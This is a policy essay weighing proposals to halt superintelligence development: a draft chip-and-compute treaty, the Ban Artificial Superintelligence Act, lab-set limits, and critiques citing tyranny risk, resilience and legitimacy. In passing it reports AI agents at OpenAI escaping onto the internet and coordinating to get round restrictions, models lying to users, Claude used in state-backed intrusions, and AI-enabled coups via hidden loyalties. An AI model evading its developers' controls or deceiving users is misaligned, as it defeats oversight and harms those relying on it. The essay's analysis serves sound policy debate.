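Advanced AI chips resemble plutonium in some useful ways. They are expensive and specialized, a few companies make nearly all of them, and training one of the most capable AI models takes thousands. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would control these chips to stop progress towards superintelligence worldwide, for decades if necessary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They don't expect developers to learn in time how to make a superintelligent system reliably do what people want, and they regard even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as unacceptable.

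The draft measures AI training by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Its main limits are these:

| Activity | Rule | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No restriction | Nobody |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Smaller AI companies, some university groups |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Companies that build leading models |
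| Owning more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Only in monitored sites | Data centre operators |
| Research towards more capable general AI | Ban | Thousands or tens of thousands of specialists |
| Using existing models | No general ban | Nobody, in most cases |

The H100 is a data centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so individuals rarely own that many. Under the ban on large training runs, nobody could train a new model on the scale of some already in public use. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is four times the limit. People could still use the existing model.

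The chip limit complements the training limits. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second. Someone secretly running 16 of them at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would give inspectors and informants plenty of time to find them. Reaching 10²² FLOP would take only about two weeks, but the draft treats training on that scale as something to monitor, not as a danger in itself.

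The lower limit would affect more people than the draft's emphasis on giant data centres suggests. If an H100 rents for about $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.1 million, but one of 10²² FLOP costs about $11,000, which a small university group can afford. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, the group would have to submit all its code in advance and let staff of a new international agency see its data. It could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, but the agency could extend the deadline repeatedly.

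Governments would find the chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, electricity use and whistleblowers. The If Anyone Builds It version gives governments 120 days to move every larger cluster into declared sites. It also presumes that anyone doing unauthorized training above the limits is trying to build superintelligence. The reasoning is the same as in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, because inspectors can count chips and operations without having to determine the owner's intent.

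### Why the draft also restricts research

If chips were all that mattered, the draft could leave researchers alone. But AI also improves because researchers find more efficient algorithms, which let a developer reach the same level of ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall just as fast. After *t* years it would be

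16 ÷ 3ᵗ

which gives about 5.3 chips after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. The limit would thus fall below a single H100 within three years. A gaming graphics card with a sixth of an H100's power would exceed it after a little more than four years. Governments would then have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable even if it is.

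They chose to restrict research to avoid that outcome. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think that limiting only chips or only algorithms would let AI advance through the other. Their approach limits the freedom of some tens of thousands of specialists to protect the privacy of everyone who owns a computer. The argument is strong if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, and it explains why they want to act before powerful AI can run on ordinary computers.

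The threefold decline is also an average, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would reduce the safe limit from 16 chips to about two as soon as it became known. Research into entirely different kinds of AI might succeed with far less computing, and counting chips would then be of little use.

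Enforcing a research ban is harder than counting chips, because people can do some of the work with pen and paper. The draft relies on the fact that few people have the skills. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, and inspectors would check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest forbidden research. Scher and colleagues want these checks to be non-invasive, but the Traube affair is a reason to doubt that they would stay that way, because an intelligence service that suspects a specialist will also want to know about the specialist's friends.

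The restrictions would cover a narrow subject but might not be stable. In the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, the agency's director-general could change the boundaries of forbidden research immediately if delay posed a security risk, so a lawful project could become illegal within a week. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of an executive council approved it. That council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Scher and colleagues instead start with the United States and China and leave other members to be added later. Under either plan, researchers in most countries would be subject to rules that their own governments had little power to change. Pettit's theory counts this kind of dependence as domination.

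Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse because, without a halt, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. Their first argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and its makers can control it. Existing surveillance is a weak justification for more, because many people object to what governments already do.

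### What changes if the halt comes late

The draft does not restrict most users of AI because it assumes that governments will stop training before anyone has built a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would need more invasive measures to control how people use it, as well as limits on training. They say the same of a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because it could find better algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips.

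Controls on the use of AI models would be hard to confine to data centres. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copies. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the weights of gpt-oss-120B, which it designed to run on a single data centre chip. Limiting people to 16 unmonitored chips would not stop them from running such a model. If a dangerous model were available in the same form, governments would have to inspect individual machines or monitor what people did with them.

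There are signs that AI is beginning to speed up AI research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

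A doubling is well short of research that runs without people. But if the same acceleration applied fully to algorithms, the compute needed for a given ability would fall ninefold each year instead of threefold, and the limit of 16 chips would drop below one in about 15 months. METR's estimate covers a broader kind of progress at one company, so this illustrates how quickly the margin could shrink and is not a forecast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that automated research could improve software especially fast because software improvements do not have to wait for more chips to be made.

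Delay has already made the draft's numbers less safe. Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that their plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it then. At a threefold yearly decline, an agreement made in late 2026 would have to set the limit at about five chips to give the same protection. This strengthens the case for acting early but weakens the claim that ordinary people would hardly notice, since many more buyers can afford five such chips than 16.

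As with Bostrom's Panopticon, the public would have to accept the restrictions before seeing the danger, and the longer governments waited, the more intrusive the restrictions would have to be. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a full agreement does not exist. They suggest building up to one in stages, starting with measures to make AI development more transparent.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

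The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, would put some of these controls into national law. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced it on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), concerns the buildings that house the chips.

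The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could devise and execute a plan to wipe out humanity or strip it of power. Developers of advanced AI would also have to pause their work. An accompanying summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

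Sanders and Casar's earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition, which covered any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would say that existing chatbots already meet it. Requiring a system to beat people in *most* domains sets a higher bar, but a court would still have to decide how to count domains.

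Besides superintelligence itself, the bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, quotes the first as the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill bars everyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of these traits, and using it only inside a company counts as deploying it.

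Schlangen objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors said in September that current models can automate research to build smarter AI, which is almost exactly the first trait on their list. It is debatable whether the doubling that METR estimated counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that the word "automate" has no such qualification. The trait of deceiving humans could cover even more models, since Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, report that current models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. Read literally, the ban on possession could then apply to a hobbyist with a downloaded model on a home computer, whom upstream control is supposed to spare.

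Schlangen also complains that the bill punishes systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. That is true, but a law against keeping enriched uranium at home also acts before any harm is done, and few people object to it. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a developer can count the operations in a training run to see whether they exceed 10²⁵, but the developer has no comparable way to measure whether a model "could lead to" something else. A vague rule gives officials more discretion, and so more power over people who have to guess what is legal. However, a limit expressed only in operations becomes weaker each year as algorithms improve, so a legislature that wants a lasting ban has some reason to mention abilities as well.

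Another objection is that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. AI developers are unusually exposed to such a rule because, as Scher and colleagues note, nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. An engineer who trained a model knowing that it might turn out to have a listed trait could face prosecution without wanting that result. Supporters could reply that this is the purpose of the rule, since a penalty for intentional violations alone would rarely apply to people who built something dangerous while hoping it would be safe.

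The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the firm.

The bill's sponsors argue that AI companies have shown they cannot be left to set their own limits. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release also says that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if their systems outran their safeguards, and it accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to keep that promise.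 Casar told reporters that no other industry sets its rules by its own tolerance for risk, and that the bill would not pause all AI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the ban.

These incidents make a good case for outside supervision of the laboratories, but a weaker one for a permanent ban. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sees arguments for a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, and wants an AI agency, but opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that the public would lose the benefits of more capable AI, which could speed up medical research and lower the cost of living. Limits on laboratories would cause this loss even if no inspector ever visited anyone's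 home. People would not know which treatments and products they had missed, and such losses rarely provoke protest.

The objection to acting alone has support from people who want a halt. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The bill tries to address this by making it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere. However, in the week the bill was introduced, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Whatever polls find about the Act, Cappelletti reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

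Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks it could win some Republican votes. It would target the development that Scher and colleagues most want to prevent. But the existing bill uses the term only once, without defining it, so a narrower version would still need to define how much help from AI is too much. A careless definition could also cover programmers at many ordinary companies who use AI to write code.

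### Limits that only laboratories would have to obey

A proposal from OpenAI's leaders would restrict far fewer people. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. Nobody outside the laboratories would have to report a chip, give up a line of research or accept monitoring at home.

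They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which inspectors could check as they would a weight of uranium. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a laboratory could stay within the limit while its systems became more dangerous.

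The proposal also lets the companies decide where to set the limits and when to raise them. The public would keep all its options, which is an advantage over the other plans, but it would have no power over those decisions. An agreement among laboratories also could not bind a developer that declined to join, or someone at home improving a model that anyone can download.

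## The case that the controls would be worse than the danger

Someone can believe that AI or engineered germs might kill billions of people and still oppose worldwide controls on them. An authority that enforced such controls would need great power, and sceptics think it could do more harm than the technology. It might become a tyranny that nobody could remove, hold back discoveries that protect people from new dangers, or have to watch everyone to enforce its limits.

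### How a tyranny could become permanent

The economist Bryan Caplan bases his case on the possibility of permanent totalitarian rule in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). By the estimates Caplan cites, the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China together killed about 110 million civilians. The best thing he can say about these regimes is that they did not last, and he asks whether totalitarian rule is inherently short-lived or these regimes ended by accident.

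Most of the evidence suggests that the major totalitarian regimes ended by accident. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were very secure even while millions starved. The Soviet Union and China changed course because the next leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. Caplan thinks such leaders moderated mainly because freer countries existed. Senior officials saw that people there were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it stagnates and may fall so far behind its rivals that they can overthrow it.

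A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its subjects would also have nowhere to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that under any world government, people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet".

Caplan worries less about surveillance than about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that detect doubters or medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely. Stalin's successors kept a whole country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and cameras would not have exposed the secret doubter rising through the party. By this reasoning, universal surveillance alone would not make Bostrom's Panopticon permanent. But Caplan was writing in 2008, when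 a police state still needed people to do most of the watching. A government whose software did that work would need fewer officials and would depend less on their loyalty.

Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) applies a similar argument to Bostrom. An authority meant to prevent catastrophe for centuries would first have to stay in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent and to suppress any invention, even a harmless one, that might strengthen a rival group. It would also want powerful weapons, and Bostrom mentions that a global institution could keep nuclear arms in case a country tried to break away. A government with the power to prevent a disaster might still not use it. Most governments could tax carbon, for example, but many subsidize fossil fuels. Tabarrok sometimes writes as if Bostrom recommended the Panopticon. Bostrom does not, but these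 incentives would affect any body with similar powers. Tabarrok also argues that even powers meant to be temporary would be extremely difficult to take back.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) extends the worry to a worldwide halt in AI development. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. A pause meant to be short could easily be extended, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. In 2011 Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. But scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, so extension is not inevitable.

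The longer a pause lasted, the cheaper it would become to train a powerful model in secret. Barnett concludes that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. *Pause For Thought*, which reviews a 2023 debate on the subject, describes a milder plan on which the participants largely agreed. Governments would ban only the largest new models and would leave smaller ones alone or regulate them roughly like medicines. This is a good answer for the first few years, but smaller models would eventually become as capable as the banned ones.

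Barnett accepts that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. He thought the evidence fell well short of that, partly because GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, seemed to understand ordinary morality and act on it. That evidence is now old, and GPT-4 was much weaker than current models. The OpenAI incident that Sanders and Casar cite, though not a catastrophe, is a reason to doubt that good behaviour in one model will carry over to more capable ones.

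### Comparing the losses

Caplan and Barnett both grant that controls could be the lesser evil, so their disagreement with Bostrom is partly about probabilities. Some symbols make it easier to see which ones matter:

- *p* is the chance of a technological catastrophe without the controls, and *r* is the share of that chance that the controls remove.
- *t*₀ is the chance of a lasting tyranny without the controls, and *t*₁ is the chance with them.
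- *C* is the loss from the catastrophe, and *T* is the loss from the tyranny.
- *K* is what the controls cost even if all goes well, including lost freedom and lost discoveries.

Ignoring the chance that both disasters happen, the expected loss is *pC* + *t*₀*T* without controls and (1 − *r*)*pC* + *t*₁*T* + *K* with them. The controls are therefore worth having if

*rpC* > (*t*₁ − *t*₀)*T* + *K*

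Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, that controls would cut it by four-fifths, that catastrophe and tyranny are equally bad and each score 100, and that *K* is zero.

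| Assumption about tyranny | *t*₀ | *t*₁ | Loss without controls | Loss with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls require a world government | 0.1% | 25% | 10.1 | 27 |
| Controls work by treaty between separate countries | 0.1% | 1% | 10.1 | 3 |
| Controls require a world government, but uncontrolled AI could also produce a tyranny | 20% | 25% | 30 | 27 |

Only the 0.1 and 25 per cent figures are Caplan's, and the rest are invented. With these numbers, controls are worth having if they add less than 8 percentage points to the chance of a lasting tyranny. A world government would add almost 25 points, while the treaty would add less than one. The result depends mostly on whether the controls need a single world authority, and much less on how strict they are. The plans that treat AI chips like uranium would leave countries separate, so Caplan's argument is much weaker against them than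 against the Panopticon.

If the chance of catastrophe were above about 31 per cent, the first result would be reversed, and even a world government would be worth the risk. On these assumptions, anyone confident of Bostrom's hypothesis should accept the controls. But permanent tyranny may be worse than the catastrophe, since civilization might recover from losing 15 per cent of its people. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction. If it were four times as bad as the catastrophe, the controls would do more harm than good if they raised the probability of permanent tyranny by more than 2 percentage points.

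Other estimates of the risk of tyranny are lower. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, puts it below 1 per cent. A shorter overview, *Stable totalitarianism*, explains that a regime would have to complete several unlikely steps, beginning with gaining control over much of the world. This is reassuring about today's world, but a global authority with its own police would already have completed that first step.

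Nobody has a sound basis for any of these figures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to such calculations in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of similar ones, but AI catastrophes have neither a record nor a precise model, and personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Policies may also have the opposite of their intended effect, so *r* could be negative. The same objection applies to estimates of tyranny, including Caplan's. He answers that explicit numbers at least let people see what they disagree about. That seems a fair defence of making the estimates, as long as nobody treats the totals as measurements.

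### Resilience instead of restriction

A negative *r* would mean that the controls made a catastrophe more likely, which could happen if they held back protective discoveries more than dangerous ones. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should have to show that it would do serious harm. He reasoned that societies learn largely by trial and error, so a policy built around the worst case also prevents that learning. The argument is persuasive for mistakes that people can survive and correct, but Bostrom is concerned about a technology whose first misuse would leave no chance to learn from it.

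Tabarrok argues that free research can protect people even from those technologies. Suppose Bostrom's urn holds one black ball and one white ball, and the white one is an antidote to the black. Someone who draws one ball at a time has an even chance of drawing the black one first, but drawing both together always provides the antidote in time. Tabarrok concludes that faster and broader research can reduce risk. The example leaves out the time between discovering something and using it. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people, so discovering both at the same time could still end in disaster.

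His point about who obeys a ban is stronger. If countries banned enriching uranium with lasers, a line of research Bostrom would give up, companies that wanted fuel for power stations would probably comply, but governments that wanted bombs might not. The ban could slow the field as a whole while leaving a larger share of the work to the people it was meant to stop.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and they base their policy on resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which uses measures such as licences, export controls or bans on downloadable models to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation depends on a barrier that could fail all at once if someone stole a model or found a much cheaper way to train one, and people who had relied on the barrier would have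 few other defences. It would also leave more of the economy running on the same few models, so a flaw in one would expose everyone who used it, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research requires.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience is computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that search software for flaws on a scale no human could match. These programs helped attackers, but they also helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems and could fix the flaws they found. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan propose using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying security experts who report flaws. To guard against biological attacks, they recommend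 screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept some upstream controls on dangerous inputs, such as screening DNA orders. They disagree with supporters of a halt mainly about restricting AI models, which are much easier to copy than a microbe is to grow and release. They describe three features that make a government measure "extraordinary" and so in need of stronger justification: it acts against harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the first two features but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it.

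Resilience also appeals to people who don't think AI is ordinary. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects that premise but still argues that it is vital not to slow down defences while adversaries improve their attacks. Jackson (2026), in a paper for the research organization RAND titled *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, wants resilience to be a core part of national AI strategy.

### Where attack outpaces defence

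Resilience works only if defenders can keep up with attackers. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automated searches for software flaws tended to favour defenders, and that restricting them would be counterproductive unless this changed. Later evidence is less favourable to this view. In September 2025 Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, with little human involvement, to try to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Claude Mythos, a later Anthropic model, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve held an urgent meeting with the heads of banks on April 7, 2026.

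These events show that the danger is growing, but not whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Software owners can use the same models as attackers to find the same flaws. Banks can afford to fix them quickly, but a small hospital may not be able to. Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They think restrictions would delay attackers by only a few months, because downloadable models are not far behind the best ones. That delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair their systems.

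The case for resilience is weaker in biology. Software companies can send a correction to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly, as Persson and Savulescu's smallpox example shows. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialized equipment and master practical skills, and that society can add obstacles at each step. This is a good answer only while those steps remain difficult, so it does not apply to Bostrom's Type-1 dangers.

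Another weakness is that resilience needs money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record on all three. They warn that if the government keeps neglecting resilience, it may have to take the extraordinary measures they oppose.

### Whether worldwide limits could work

Some critics doubt that global limits could work. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that every country has the right to decide how it uses AI, except where a use could cause truly catastrophic harm. He writes that it "remains to be seen" how that exception could be enforced without a global surveillance system "over all uses of AI". He supports diplomacy on the subject but would focus mostly on domestic rules, under which companies could choose to accept inspection by private bodies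 in return for protection from some lawsuits.

American export controls on AI chips show how trouble enforcing a rule can lead a government to widen it. The controls began in October 2022 as narrow limits on sales to China. Smugglers and intermediaries found ways round them, and within about two years the US government had drawn up rules on chips, large data centres and advanced models that covered every country. Ball thinks the controls worked reasonably well despite this, though they also gave China a reason to develop its own chips. The Trump administration dropped the worldwide rules in May 2025.

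Ball's objection is to policing how people use AI, so it applies only partly to a plan that limits how companies train it. Inspectors can check a large data centre without reading anyone's conversations. His objection becomes much stronger once people can download a dangerous model.

The claim that controls would fail is also in some tension with the claim that they would create a permanent tyranny, since rules that nobody can enforce will not produce one. Barnett addresses this by presenting two possibilities. A long pause might collapse because some country could become extremely rich by breaking it, just as tax havens survive because they profit from undercutting everyone else. Or governments might refuse to let it collapse and keep adding powers until it held. Either outcome counts against a long pause, but they are alternatives, so a critic cannot give both full weight.

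### How unrestrained AI could concentrate power

The comparison changes if leaving AI uncontrolled could also lead to tyranny. In the table, raising the chance that it does from 0.1 to 20 per cent makes even a world government the slightly better choice. Scher and colleagues use a version of this argument to defend a halt.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and coups often fail because these people refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that protection. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obey one person, or someone inside an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government later adopted. Caplan argues that a loss of faith among officials helped end earlier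 tyrannies, and a ruler who relied on AI would have less to fear from this.

In a discussion with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its owner could use it to reorder world politics. So far he has been right about AI, as rivals have matched leading models within months. But if AI speeds up AI research, as METR's estimate suggests it has begun to do, a lead of a few months could matter much more.

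This reply is an argument for some controls and against others. A halt that applied to every developer would keep anyone from gaining the advantage. A licensing system that left advanced AI to a few approved companies, or a ban with an exception for the military, could give the advantage to the people most able to abuse it. Governments that want to prevent a concentration of power therefore have to restrict themselves as well as the public, and it is much less clear who would enforce the restrictions on governments.

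### Buterin's middle course

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes both dangers seriously. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralization or democracy. He wants to speed up technologies that make people harder to attack, especially those that work without an authority deciding who is dangerous. Air filters, for example, protect everyone in a building from a new virus without anyone having to identify who released it. His list also includes vaccines, early detection of outbreaks, software that can be mathematically proven free of certain flaws, and tools that help people judge what is true online.

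Buterin's proposal resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but he puts more emphasis on who controls the defences. A network of cameras might also prevent attacks, but unlike an air filter, it would give its operators power over everyone else.

Buterin recognizes that defences might not be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he first suggests making those who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for harm. If that did not seem strong enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Every industrial-scale AI chip would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The same signatures would cover all the chips, so the bodies could not shut down only one country's or company's chips.

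This design removes much of what makes surveillance oppressive. Nobody would have to inspect what a chip was doing, and the three bodies could not use their power to punish a particular critic. But they would hold a great deal of power over everyone at once, because a shutdown would take away most of the AI that hospitals and businesses relied on, as well as the laboratories' AI. Ball warns that controls built into chips could also create a security flaw in every machine, and he notes that Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks partly through access that the law required for police wiretaps. Someone who broke into Buterin's system might not learn any secrets but could perhaps switch off much of the world's AI.

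The pause would also be hard to extend by force. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At that rate, researchers would need about two years to make up for a 90 per cent cut in computing power and about four to make up for a 99 per cent cut, provided that their work did not slow down. That fits Buterin's aim of buying time for defences. But manufacturers would have to build the mechanism into chips years before anyone knew whether the world would need it. All three bodies would also have to sign to end a pause, so if one refused, the pause would continue without any further decision.

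## Whether limits need the public's consent to be legitimate

Buterin's plan would let three international bodies switch off most of the world's AI, although voters would not have chosen them. Whether they would have the right to do this depends on what gives a government its authority. One view is that a government earns the right to make binding rules by keeping people alive, and the other is that it needs the consent of the people it rules, however good its reasons are.

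### Protection in place of consent

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, near the end of the English civil wars. He thought that people without a common power over them would live in a war of all against all, and that they should accept almost any ruler who could end it. Hobbes did require a kind of consent, but he thought a promise was binding even when made to a conqueror out of fear of death, so nearly any government that kept the peace would have the consent it needed.

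In the 1970s, two writers extended this reasoning to dangers that build up over generations. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974) that population growth, nuclear weapons and environmental damage would force industrial societies to restrain their growth. He doubted that voters would accept the loss of income this required for the sake of descendants they would never meet. He expected, with dread, that perhaps only authoritarian governments could impose such restraint. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people may gamble with their own lives but never with the existence of humanity. Because future people cannot vote, he feared that elected governments would serve present interests. Few autocracies have been well-intentioned or well-informed, but Jonas thought that one that was both could impose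 sacrifices more easily than a democracy.

*Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021) separates two levels of legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways they can accept, which today usually means democratically and with respect for rights. Normally a government can do both. When it cannot, Mittiga argues that safety comes first, because nobody can enjoy rights or democracy in a society that has collapsed. On this view, governments facing climate catastrophe might be justified in restricting meat, censoring climate denial or overturning a referendum that rejected a carbon tax. He means this as a warning to act before such measures become necessary.

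Mittiga argues that a government already lacks foundational legitimacy if it could not respond to a plausible future threat. This part of the standard matters most for new technologies. By this standard, a government that waited for the first home-made pandemic before preparing any defence would lose its right to rule before anyone fell ill.

Mittiga argues that emergency measures are legitimate only if they are necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the danger requires. The government also must not be the source of the danger. He gives the example of Chile in 2019, where the government sent militarized police against student protests over a metro fare increase, then declared martial law when the protests grew. Peaceful solutions were available, so the emergency did not make the government's actions legitimate.

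In *Democracy and Climate Action*, the political scientist Macartan Humphreys objects that the argument could rule out democratic policies without making authoritarian ones legitimate. If a policy that would destroy the society cannot be legitimate, and in some emergency every democratic policy would destroy it, then perhaps no policy would be legitimate in that emergency. Humphreys also questions whether survival has to come first, because a society might knowingly risk its survival for something it values more.

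The evidence on whether authoritarian rule works is also disputed. Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, argue that democracies have done better on climate change, partly because information flows more freely and officials have to answer for failures. Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, replies that no good evidence favours either kind of government and that nearly all governments have failed. Mueller (2023) doubts that an authoritarian government would be run by neutral experts free of special interests. *Democratic Legitimacy despite climate Emergency* cites another critic, Poscharsky, who argues that safety itself depends on access to information. This objection is especially serious for controls on dangerous knowledge, because a government that silenced everyone who discussed a weakness in its defences would probably learn of the weakness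 too late.

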